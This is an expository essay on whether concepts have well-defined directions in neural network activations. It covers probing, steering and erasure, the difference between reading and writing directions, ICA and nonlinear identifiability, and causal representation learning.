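# When a Concept Has a Well-Defined Location in Learned Representations

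## What it means for a concept to have a location

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, the activation h, and passes it to the next layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, try to find concepts in these vectors. A concept here is a property of inputs that can take different values, such as the tense of a verb or the sentiment of a review. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, or to a subspace spanned by a few directions, and that an activation's position along the direction gives the concept's value. If they are right, the concept has a location where an engineer can read it, remove it or strengthen it.

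The assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which stated that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. By the survey's count, two new papers used the term in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers invoke the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing it.

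### Four methods and what they take for granted

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activations. They run the network on labeled inputs, record the activation vector h at one layer, and fit a weight vector w and an offset c so that the sign of w·h + c matches the label. Calling w "the direction of the concept" assumes that the network stores the concept along the vector that best separates the labels.

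The difference-in-means vector is the average activation over inputs that express the concept minus the average over inputs that do not. Computing it requires no classifier. The method assumes that everything else about the inputs averages out and that the remaining difference describes a shift that individual inputs share.

Erasure edits activations so that a given class of classifiers, usually linear ones, can no longer predict the concept. A typical edit deletes the part of the activation h that lies in some subspace. This works as intended only if the concept lies inside that subspace and other concepts mostly lie outside it.

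Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to the activation while the model runs. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this as replacing the activation h with h + αd, where d is often a difference-in-means vector and the coefficient α sets the strength. The same d is used for every input, so the method assumes that adding d has the same effect whatever the starting activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links the reliability of steering to the question of when the linear hypothesis holds, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) treats the hypothesis as the implicit foundation of probing, steering and erasure.

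### One concept, two directions

A very small model is enough to show that "the direction of a concept" is ambiguous. Let activations have only two entries, and let two independent concepts s and t each take the values +1 and −1. The activation is

h = s·a + t·b, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8).

The four possible activations are (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8) for s = +1, and (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8) for s = −1. With t fixed at either value, changing s from −1 to +1 moves the activation by 2a. The vector a is therefore the writing direction of s, the direction along which the activation moves when only s changes.

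The dot product of h with a is s + 0.6t, which mixes in the other concept. For w·h to equal s exactly, the vector w must satisfy w·a = 1 and w·b = 0, and the only such vector is w = (1, −0.75). This w is the reading direction of s, and an ideal linear probe would find it. It has length 1.25, so the cosine between w and a is 1/1.25 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. "The direction of s" could therefore mean either a or w, even with no noise and only two concepts.

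Confusing the probe's direction with the writing direction causes errors in both steering and erasure. In terms of the writing directions, w is about 1.56a − 0.94b, so steering with the probe's weights raises s but also lowers t. Deleting the component of h along a leaves (0, 0.8t), which has no trace of s, but deleting the component along w leaves (0.6s + t)·b, from which a classifier can still guess s correctly in three cases out of four. The difference-in-means vector works better because it equals 2a, but this is true only because s and t are independent. If t agreed with s on three quarters of the inputs, the vector would be 2a + b.

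Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analyse the same structure in general, using "cat" and "happy" as examples. Their condition for accurate reading is that each feature's reading vector be nearly orthogonal to the other features' writing vectors. The writing vectors need not be orthogonal to one another. They construct sets of features in which each feature's reading and writing vectors are almost at right angles, yet linear probes still recover every value to within a small error. They do this by adding one large vector to all the writing vectors and a different one to all the reading vectors. These two added vectors are nearly orthogonal, so they barely affect the readings, though they largely determine the angle between each feature's two vectors. If all the reading and writing vectors must have length close to one, each feature's reading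 vector nearly coincides with its writing vector.

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings face the same gap. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder gives weight to sources that carry no relevant signal in order to cancel noise they share with sources that do. The paper corrects for this with the Haufe transformation, which multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the recordings and divides by the variance of the target. In the running example, the covariance matrix is aaᵀ + bbᵀ and the variance of s is 1. Multiplying the matrix by the reading direction w gives a(a·w) + b(b·w), which equals the writing direction a.

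Trained networks show the gap as well. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. They measured the true displacement as the difference between an image's activations with and without the concept. On three datasets and at all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, vectors of the difference-in-means kind lay closer to the true displacement than classifier weights did, while the classifier weights separated the two groups better. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give this difference as their reason for building interventions in language models from class means rather than probe weights.

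### Three claims under one name

The running example has three properties that discussions of the linear hypothesis often conflate. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, define each one formally. Separability means that a linear classifier can distinguish the concept's values. Constant displacement means that changing only the concept moves the activation by the same vector, wherever it starts. Additivity means that every concept has such a vector and that the activation for a combination of concepts is the sum of their vectors.

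Definitions of constant displacement differ in how much they hold constant. Sonthalia and colleagues use a definition that lets the displacement's length vary between inputs and, read literally, even its sign. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) requires each displacement to be a positive multiple of one unit vector, which fixes the sign but not the length. Sonthalia and colleagues' definition of additivity fixes the length too. A steering method that applies one coefficient to all inputs relies on something close to this strict version.

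Small changes to the example can make one claim true and another false. If we add an interaction between the concepts, so that h = s·a + t·b + 0.5·s·t·b, the probe w still returns s without error because w·b = 0. But switching s on now moves the activation by 2a + b when t = +1 and by 2a − b when t = −1, and these changes point about 47 degrees apart. So s has a perfect reading direction but no single writing direction. A researcher who computes the difference in means will still get a single vector, 2a, which matches neither change.

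The opposite failure, in which concepts add but a linear probe cannot read one of them, is just as easy to construct. Let the activation be a single number, s + 2t, where s and t are each +1 or −1. Changing s from −1 to +1 always adds 2, whatever the value of t. Yet s = +1 gives the values 3 and −1, while s = −1 gives 1 and −3, so no threshold separates the two pairs. A nonlinear decoder can still recover s perfectly because all four values differ. Garg and colleagues quantify this gap for a layer that stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. If the features are stored additively, on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons suffice for a nonlinear decoder, but a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k).

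In real networks, a concept's direction is often not the same everywhere. Sonthalia and colleagues examined 46 image encoders on changes such as "two to three" and "dry to wet", each in visually unrelated settings: handwritten digits, raised fingers, groups of spheres. Within a single setting, they detected a consistent direction for "two to three" in every combination of model and setting. That direction carried over to another setting in only 46.9% of comparisons, and the direction for "dry to wet" did so in 18.3%. They counted a direction as detected if the steps between paired images aligned with it more than the steps between random pairs did, which is not a high bar. For clean and dirty carpets in one supervised model, a direction passed with an average cosine of 0.20 between the individual steps and the estimated direction. The steps are also imprecise, because photographs that differ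 in exactly one concept hardly exist and each image had to be matched with its nearest counterpart.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar result in language models. They took internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, inserted each into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled the state by whether the answer was correct. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, linear probes predicted this label on unseen questions with an average score of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rotating the activation towards a direction built from each question's own states raised accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, but rotating it towards the average of those directions over a task left accuracy at 46%. The label was therefore separable across questions, although the direction that raised accuracy differed between them. This may be because a direction built from a single question's successful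 states carries part of that question's answer.

### Identifiability

Everything so far concerns one trained network. A concept has a location in a stronger sense if the data and the training objective determine its direction, so that a second network, trained equally well, would have it too. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence determines it, but the evidence almost never determines a representation completely. For example, swapping two coordinates of a layer, along with the matching weights in the next, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Results in this field therefore narrow the answer only to a stated equivalence class, a set of answers that fit the evidence equally well.

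*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of identifiability. Underlying factors z generate each observation x through an unknown mixing function g, so that x = g(z). An encoder f, the part of the network that computes the representation, turns x into learned coordinates f(x). The encoder identifies the factors up to a class of transformations if the combined map f(g(z)), from true factors to learned coordinates, belongs to that class. The paper's example is an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Three classes of transformations are commonly used.

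| Class | Learned coordinates | In the circuit | What is left of a factor's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | PDz, where P reorders the factors and D rescales each one | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) | A coordinate of its own, with unknown position, sign and unit |
| Elementwise nonlinear | A smooth invertible function of one factor in each coordinate | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) | A coordinate of its own, but equal changes in the factor give unequal steps |
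| Invertible linear (affine) | Az + c, with A invertible | Every coordinate mixes all four | A reading and a writing direction, but no coordinate of its own |

A representation is disentangled if each coordinate depends on only one factor. Permutation, rescaling and elementwise functions keep it disentangled, but a general affine map entangles it. An affine guarantee is still quite useful for probing and steering. If the learned coordinates are Az + c, then column j of A is the writing direction of factor j, and row j of the inverse of A is its reading direction. In the running example, the columns of A are a and b, and the first row of the inverse is w. The guarantee ensures that both directions exist, but it does not provide a way to find them without labels, because it does not single out any coordinate as the concept.

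It does not fix angles either. Suppose a second network has activation (s, t). An invertible linear map connects it to the running example, and a next layer that begins with a weight matrix can absorb the map, so the two networks can compute the same outputs. In the second network the reading and writing directions of s are both (1, 0), so their cosine is 1 instead of 0.8. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. When an invertible matrix A changes activations by h → Ah, writing vectors change by v → Av, while reading vectors change by the inverse transpose, w → A⁻ᵀw. Any such change preserves the products w·a = 1 and w·b = 0, but it preserves cosines only if A is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform scaling. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert between probe weights and steering vectors consistently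 under all invertible maps, even though software stores both as lists of the same length. Converting between them requires choosing an inner product, which is a convention for measuring lengths and angles.

Park and colleagues made such a choice for language models, and with that choice the measurement and intervention versions of the hypothesis agree. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

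The definition from Joshi and colleagues compares the representation with the true factors. A weaker requirement is that networks agree with one another. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name both requirements in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if any two optimal training runs produce the same representation, up to a transformation from the stated class. It is structurally identifiable if every optimal run matches the factors that generated the data, up to such a transformation. Both definitions allow a small error ε, since exact agreement is unrealistic.

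Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, at least when ε is zero, because if two runs both match the true factors up to invertible maps of the class, composing those maps matches the runs to each other. The converse is false. If every optimal run returned the coordinates s + t and s − t, apart from order and scale, the runs would agree up to permutation and rescaling, but each coordinate would still mix the two concepts. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a coordinate is the intended concept, and there are proofs that data alone cannot establish this without further assumptions.

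Any proposed direction raises three questions that need separate evidence, one of which is whether the network has such a direction. Lee and colleagues argue that this question has an answer only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, and that a "yes" can mean either that the concept is linearly readable from the activation or that the network's later computation uses it. A probe tests only whether the concept is readable. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one direction.

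If some equally good networks lack a concept's direction, that direction depends on the particular training run, and we may learn little about the next model from a probe or steering vector based on it.

The concept that has a location may not be the one the researchers named. The circuit's four factors obey two physical laws, so temperature and current alone fix the other two. Joshi and colleagues note that one cannot tell from a representation whether two factors or four is the right description. The choice of labels also matters in trained networks. Lee and colleagues describe a small model, studied by Nanda and colleagues, that was trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white discs reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A researcher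 who used only the colour labels could easily have concluded that the model does not represent the board linearly.

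## Proofs that data alone cannot fix the concepts

A probe needs labels, and whoever writes the labels has already decided what the concepts are. An alternative would be to infer, from enough unlabelled data, which factors generated the observations and take those factors as the concepts. Statisticians have had results on this problem since the 1950s. Whether it can be solved depends mostly on how the factors combine to produce the data.

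### Linear mixtures

The goal of independent component analysis (ICA) is to recover hidden sources from observations that mix them, such as recordings from several microphones that each pick up several people talking. In the linear version, the observation is x = Az + c, where z lists the sources and both the matrix A and the offset c are unknown. The model assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

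Some ambiguity is unavoidable. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, lists three changes that leave every observation unchanged: doubling a source while halving its column of A, reordering the sources along with their columns, and moving a constant from a source into c. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, showed that these are the only ambiguities if A is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve. Apart from the constant shift, this is recovery up to permutation and rescaling, the strongest guarantee in the table above. The columns of A are the sources' writing directions, so unlabelled data determine each direction up to its length and sign.

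The running example, h = s·a + t·b with s and t equal to +1 or −1, shows how this is possible. Its four activations are the corners of a parallelogram with edges 2a and 2b. A second explanation uses the sources s′ = (s + t)/√2 and t′ = (s − t)/√2, with writing directions (a + b)/√2, about (1.13, 0.57), and (a − b)/√2, about (0.28, −0.57). It reproduces all four activations, and its sources are uncorrelated with variance 1, just like s and t. But they are not independent, because s′ is zero exactly when t′ is not. Requiring independent sources therefore rules out the second explanation, while requiring only uncorrelated ones does not.

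If s and t were Gaussian, the data could not distinguish them from s′ and t′, or from any other rotation of the pair. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating them gives two independent standard Gaussians again. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the failure by counting equations. Apart from its means, a Gaussian distribution over n variables has only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of A.

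Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in the textbook *Independent Component Analysis*, note that when some sources are Gaussian and others are not, the non-Gaussian sources can still be estimated, but the Gaussian ones remain mixed with each other. If only one source is Gaussian, it can be estimated too, because there is no other Gaussian source for it to mix with. This result rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) gives as the basis of Comon's proof. According to the theorem, if two linear combinations of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both is Gaussian.

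In practice, searching for the least Gaussian projections of the data tends to find the sources, because mixing independent variables usually makes them look more Gaussian. One measure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian. In the running example, s and t each have a kurtosis of −2, while the equal mixture s′ has −1. Forré proves that among mixtures of variance 1, the absolute kurtosis is largest at a single source, as long as some source has non-zero kurtosis. Principal component analysis uses only correlations and returns orthogonal directions, so it could not find a and b, which are about 53 degrees apart.

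Forré's general theorem also covers cases with more sources than dimensions. If no source is Gaussian and no two columns of A are parallel, every column is still identifiable up to scale. So a layer that stores more features than it has neurons could in principle have identifiable writing directions, although recovering the feature values would be a separate problem. Forré also allows for Gaussian noise if the columns of A are linearly independent and no source contains an independent Gaussian component. Both results assume that the sources are independent and add linearly. Real concepts are often correlated, and whether they add linearly is part of what a test of the linear representation hypothesis is supposed to establish.

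### Nonlinear mixtures

The pixels of a photograph are not a linear function of the position, size and lighting of the objects in it. The natural generalisation is x = g(z), where g is an unknown invertible mixing function. If s and t are independent, so are s³ and tanh t, so at best each variable can be recovered up to an invertible function of that variable alone. The more serious problem is that two nonlinear mixtures of s and t can also be independent, even when each depends strongly on both.

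Darmois's construction always produces such mixtures. Let s and t be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be x₁ = s + t and x₂ = t.

1. Replace x₁ by the fraction of all observations that have a smaller x₁. Call the result y₁. It is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Among observations with the same x₁, replace x₂ by the fraction that have a smaller x₂. Call the result y₂. It is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, and therefore independent of y₁.

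Where s + t is at most 1, the formulas are y₁ = (s + t)²/2 and y₂ = t/(s + t). The point s = 0.2, t = 0.4 gives (0.18, 0.67). Changing only s, to 0.4, gives (0.32, 0.50), so both coordinates change. The pair (y₁, y₂) determines the observation and its entries are independent, but neither entry is a function of s alone or t alone.

The mixing in this example was linear and the sources are not Gaussian, so by Comon's theorem a method restricted to linear maps would recover s and t. If the method may also use nonlinear maps, a false solution fits the same data equally well.

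In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen turned the recipe into a general result, which Hyvärinen and colleagues present in their textbook. Given any set of independent uniform variables and one further variable, they construct a new uniform variable that is independent of that set. Repeating the step turns n observed variables into n independent components. Applying an invertible linear map to the observations first generally gives different components, and no simple transformation converts one set into the other. If nothing restricts the mixing function, there are infinitely many solutions.

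*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that this construction has an absurd consequence. The component y₁ depends only on x₁, and any observed variable could have been chosen as x₁. If independence were enough to identify the factors behind an image, the brightness of an arbitrary pixel would count as one of them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction returns independent components even when the true sources are dependent. Independence among learned coordinates is therefore no evidence that they are the real factors. Restricting attention to non-Gaussian sources does not help either, because a nonlinear function of one variable can give it almost any distribution.

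The textbook also reports an argument by Lin that explains why linear mixing is easier to identify than nonlinear mixing. Near any one point, a smooth mixing function is approximately linear, so a matrix can describe it. The independence of the n sources puts n(n − 1)/2 constraints on that matrix, but another n(n − 1)/2 numbers remain undetermined even when the scales of the sources are fixed. If the mixing is linear, the same matrix applies everywhere, so constraints from a second point can determine the remaining numbers. If the mixing is nonlinear, the matrix at the second point is different and has its own unknowns.

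### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

In the 2010s, several research groups proposed networks meant to learn disentangled representations from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no such method can work in general.

Their Theorem 1 concerns d ≥ 2 independent factors z with a joint density. There are infinitely many invertible functions f from the range of z onto itself for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z and each coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. Specifically, the partial derivative of coordinate i with respect to factor j is non-zero almost everywhere, for all i and j. The paper calls the factors and their transformed versions completely entangled.

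The proof builds f in stages.

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, the probability that the factor takes a value no larger than the one observed. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each uniform value by the point at which a standard Gaussian has that cumulative probability. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, that has no zero entries. The result is again a set of independent standard Gaussians, by the symmetry that defeats linear ICA.
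4. Undo stages 2 and 1, so that each coordinate returns to its original distribution.

Only stage 3 mixes factors. By the chain rule, the derivative of coordinate i with respect to factor j is the non-zero matrix entry in row i, column j multiplied by other non-zero numbers, so it is also non-zero. Locatello and colleagues also give a formula that yields a different suitable matrix for each value of a continuous parameter, so the family is infinite.

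For two factors uniform between 0 and 1, stage 1 changes nothing. With a 45-degree rotation, four points move as follows.

| Factors | As Gaussians | After the rotation | Mapped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

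Individual points move a long way, but the distribution is still uniform on the unit square. Rotating the square directly would have turned it into a diamond, which is easy to detect. Mapping the points to a Gaussian before rotating them avoids this because a Gaussian cloud is round, so rotation doesn't change its shape.

The table also shows that the new coordinates are not even an affine mixture of the factors. Raising the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 moves them by (0.32, 0.32) when the second factor is 0.5, and by (0.32, 0.15) when it is 0.9. These displacements point about 20 degrees apart, so the first factor, which used to have its own coordinate, no longer has a constant writing direction.

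Suppose a disc's size and brightness, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, are the factors z that generate pictures through x = g(z). Define new factors ẑ = f(z), where f preserves the factors' distribution but changing any one entry of ẑ changes both size and brightness. If these new factors generate pictures through x = g(f⁻¹(ẑ)), both processes produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that is given only pictures must therefore return the same representation in both cases, so if it separates size from brightness, it fails to separate the entries of ẑ. The distribution of pictures gives no reason to prefer size and brightness, even though we find them more natural. Knowing the factors' distribution in advance doesn't help either, because z and ẑ have the same distribution. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists two general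 ways to construct false solutions, Darmois's recipe and maps that, like f, preserve the sources' distribution.

### The experiments of 2019

An impossibility proof for arbitrary data does not settle whether the methods of the time worked on the data people actually used. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. The variants add penalties that limit how much information the numbers carry or push them towards independence. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using seven datasets of simple images, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. They knew the factors behind each image, so they could score every model on six published measures of disentanglement.

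The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one, and no method consistently outperformed the others.

This would be tolerable if one could train many models and keep the best, but the researchers found no way to identify the best without labels. Quantities computed from images alone, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. The researchers also took the setting that scored best on one labelled dataset and used it on another. With the same measure of disentanglement, the resulting model equalled or beat a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. When the dataset and measure both stayed the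 same and only the seed changed, the figure was 80.7%. Good settings therefore carry over to some extent, but a bad seed can still produce a poor model.

The penalties also failed in a less expected way. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every number, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. The penalties made the sampled numbers less correlated with one another, as intended. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

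*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, extended it to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. The experiments used one small convolutional architecture, mostly synthetic images, and a range of penalty strengths fixed in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths. The results provide little evidence about the networks in use today. But they show that the difficulty also arose outside artificial counterexamples, because the methods' built-in preferences did not reliably lead to the intended factors even on very simple images.

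### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also requires that our assumptions allow the false explanation. If the factors are uniform, requiring linear mixing rules out the false explanation g(f⁻¹(ẑ)), which is not linear, and Comon's theorem applies. Other assumptions can also make recovery possible, for example that the data come from several environments, as *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) notes.

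In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues explain that even infinite data would not help, because the two explanations agree on the whole distribution. But they add that the proof does not account for whatever structure real data may have. An architecture and training procedure favor some solutions over others, and these inductive biases may lead a model to z rather than f(z), but only if they suit the way the data arose. They recommend that researchers state such biases openly, or use a few labels or some weaker form of supervision. The same recommendation applies to methods that extract features from activations without labels, such as sparse autoencoders. Reconstructing the activations well does not ensure that the features are the right ones, so if they are, the reason must be an assumption such as sparsity.

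The theorem does not apply to most work on concept directions. In that work, the researcher records the activations of one trained network and has a label for each input. Activations and labels are both observed, so enough data will determine how they are related. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the theorem against probing in general.

In the worked example, suppose a network has learned the entangled coordinates v₁ and v₂, and we want to know whether the first original factor exceeds 0.5. Inverting the rotation shows that it does exactly when v₁ + v₂ is greater than 1. A linear probe trained with labels could therefore read the concept perfectly, although neither coordinate represents it. Thresholded at 0.5, v₁ alone would agree with the label in 75% of cases. The chance that it would match the labels of 20 random examples is about 0.3%, so 20 labels would almost certainly rule out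 v₁ as the concept, which no amount of unlabelled data could do.

Even with labels, a concept may not correspond to a direction. If the concept is whether the first factor exceeds 0.9, its boundary in the entangled coordinates runs through (0.50, 0.97), (0.82, 0.82) and (0.97, 0.50). These points do not lie on a line, so a linear probe can only approximate the concept.

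## Theorems that recover concepts from extra structure

Researchers can often get partial information more easily than a label for every concept, such as the time of each recording, a label for something other than the concept, datasets from before and after a disturbance, or pairs of inputs that differ in only a few respects. Any of these can determine the underlying factors if certain assumptions hold.

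The proofs follow a common pattern. If a second set of factors ẑ explains the data as well as the true factors z, some invertible map τ converts one into the other. With unlabelled data, infinitely many entangling maps are possible, as Locatello and colleagues proved. Extra structure adds constraints that τ must satisfy. A proof succeeds if it shows that the only remaining maps are harmless, such as reordering and rescaling the factors.

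### An observed auxiliary variable

Suppose we observe a second variable u, such as the time or a class label, alongside each observation x. The factors may depend on u, but they must be independent of one another for any fixed value of u. Each value of u gives an environment with its own distribution of factors, while the mixing function stays the same.

Two Gaussian factors show how this helps. In the first environment, z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so rotating them by 45 degrees gives another independent pair. In the second environment, z₁ has variance 4. The rotated factors now have a correlation of 0.6, which rules them out. If the second environment had raised the mean of z₁ instead of its variance, the rotated factors would have stayed independent, and the data could not have ruled them out.

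Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove a general version for any injective mixing function. They assume that the density of each factor in environment u has the form

p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) · exp(λᵢ₁(u)·Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)·Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)).

The k functions T are the factor's sufficient statistics, and only their weights λ depend on u. A Gaussian with varying mean and variance has k = 2, with statistics z and z². For n factors, the theorem requires nk + 1 distinct values of u. Subtracting the weights at one of these values from the weights at the other nk must give an invertible matrix L, so the weights must vary in nk independent ways. Ten Gaussian factors with varying mean and variance therefore require 21 environments.

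The proof removes the ambiguity in three steps.

1. Write the log density of x in each environment as the log density of the factors plus a term for how much the mixing function stretches volume near x. The second term is unknown, but it is the same in every environment.
2. Subtract the equation for one environment from the equations for the others. The volume terms cancel, whatever the mixing function.
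3. Invert L. The result is T(z) = A·T̂(ẑ) + c, where A is an invertible matrix. The true statistics are an affine function of the learned ones.

For two Gaussian factors, Step 3 implies that z₁ and z₁² are both weighted sums of ẑ₁, ẑ₁², ẑ₂, ẑ₂² and a constant. These sums contain no fourth powers and no product ẑ₁ẑ₂. Therefore z₁ cannot contain a squared term, because z₁² would then contain a fourth power, and it cannot contain both ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, because z₁² would then contain their product. So z₁ equals one learned factor up to scale and shift. The general theorem for k ≥ 2 recovers each factor up to reordering and an invertible function of that factor alone.

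If only the means of the Gaussians vary, the single statistic is z itself, and the proof establishes only that z = Aẑ + c. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that no guarantee stronger than this affine one is possible in this case.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, allow densities without this form, provided there are 2n + 1 values of u at which the first and second derivatives of the factors' log densities vary independently. They train a network to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u comes from a different observation. An ideal classifier computes log p(x | u) − log p(x), in which the volume terms cancel again, and its hidden units match the factors up to an invertible function of each.

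A network can be highly accurate on such a task without separating the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues generated data in which one observed variable was enough to identify the environment. An earlier contrastive method classified these data accurately but did not recover the factors. Their own method, a variational autoencoder that also receives u, recovered them. In another simulation, with five factors and 40 environments, its learned coordinates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors. Three autoencoders without u failed to recover the factors. These simulations met the theorem's assumptions by construction.

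Real images often come with a usable u, such as a caption, a soundtrack or a class label. The variability condition is much harder to satisfy, because u has to affect every factor, and in sufficiently different ways. A topic label doesn't help identify tense if the share of past-tense verbs is the same for every topic. The factors must also be independent within each environment, but length and sentiment are probably dependent even among restaurant reviews.

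Text poses a further problem because words are discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem covered discrete observations, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations still suggest that recovery is possible. Activations are continuous and could serve as the observations instead, but the theorem also requires continuous factors, and tense is discrete.

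### Interventions on the factors

In causal representation learning, the factors may cause one another. The extra data come from interventions, each of which changes how one or more factors arise. A soft intervention alters a factor's dependence on its causes, a perfect intervention removes that dependence but leaves the factor random, and a do-intervention sets the factor to a fixed value. Most of the results below do not require the researcher to know which factor an intervention affected or to observe the same item before and after it.

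*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies factors whose causal relations and mixing function are both linear. Data collected without interventions, together with data from one perfect intervention on each factor, is enough to recover the causal graph and the factors, and in the worst case recovery requires that many interventions.

Their two-factor example shows that the factors may not be identifiable when one of them has no intervention. Let z₂ = ε₂ and z₁ = −z₂ + ε₁, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise, and let the observation be x = (−2z₁ + 2z₂, 2z₁ − z₂). The only intervention reduces the variance of z₂. Substituting the noise terms gives x = (−2ε₁ + 4ε₂, 2ε₁ − 3ε₂). A model whose factors are ε₁ and ε₂, with no causal link between them, therefore reproduces the data both with and without the intervention.

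Both models read z₂ as x₁ + x₂, but its writing direction differs between them. In the first model it is (2, −1), the effect of raising z₂ while z₁ stays fixed. In the second it is (4, −3), about 10 degrees away, because it includes the fall in z₁ that z₂ causes. So the intervention on z₂ determines how to read z₂ but not how to write it. A perfect intervention on z₁ would cut the causal link from z₂ to z₁ and determine the writing direction too.

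The proof subtracts the inverse covariance matrix of x before the intervention from the one after it. In the example, the difference is a matrix with 3 in every entry. It has rank 1, and its columns are multiples of (1, 1), the reading direction of z₂. In general, the difference has rank 1 if the affected factor has no causes among the other factors, and rank 2 otherwise. The rank therefore shows which factors come first in the causal graph.

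Soft interventions determine less, because they reveal which factors are upstream of which but may leave a learned factor mixed with its ancestors. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) drops the requirement that each intervention affect only one factor, but its result covers only do-interventions and linear mixing.

The mixing need not be linear if the factors are simple. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) allow any injective differentiable mixing function but require Gaussian factors with linear causal relations. Their proof takes the log ratio of the densities of x with and without an intervention. The volume terms cancel, as they did with the auxiliary variable, leaving a quadratic function of the factors, so τ must be linear. They complete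 the proof by extending Squires and colleagues' argument. With one perfect intervention per factor, the data determine the factors up to reordering and rescaling. Ten factors need 11 datasets, compared with 21 above, even though the factors may now depend on one another. With soft interventions, Buchholz and colleagues recover the factors only up to an invertible linear map, together with their causal order.

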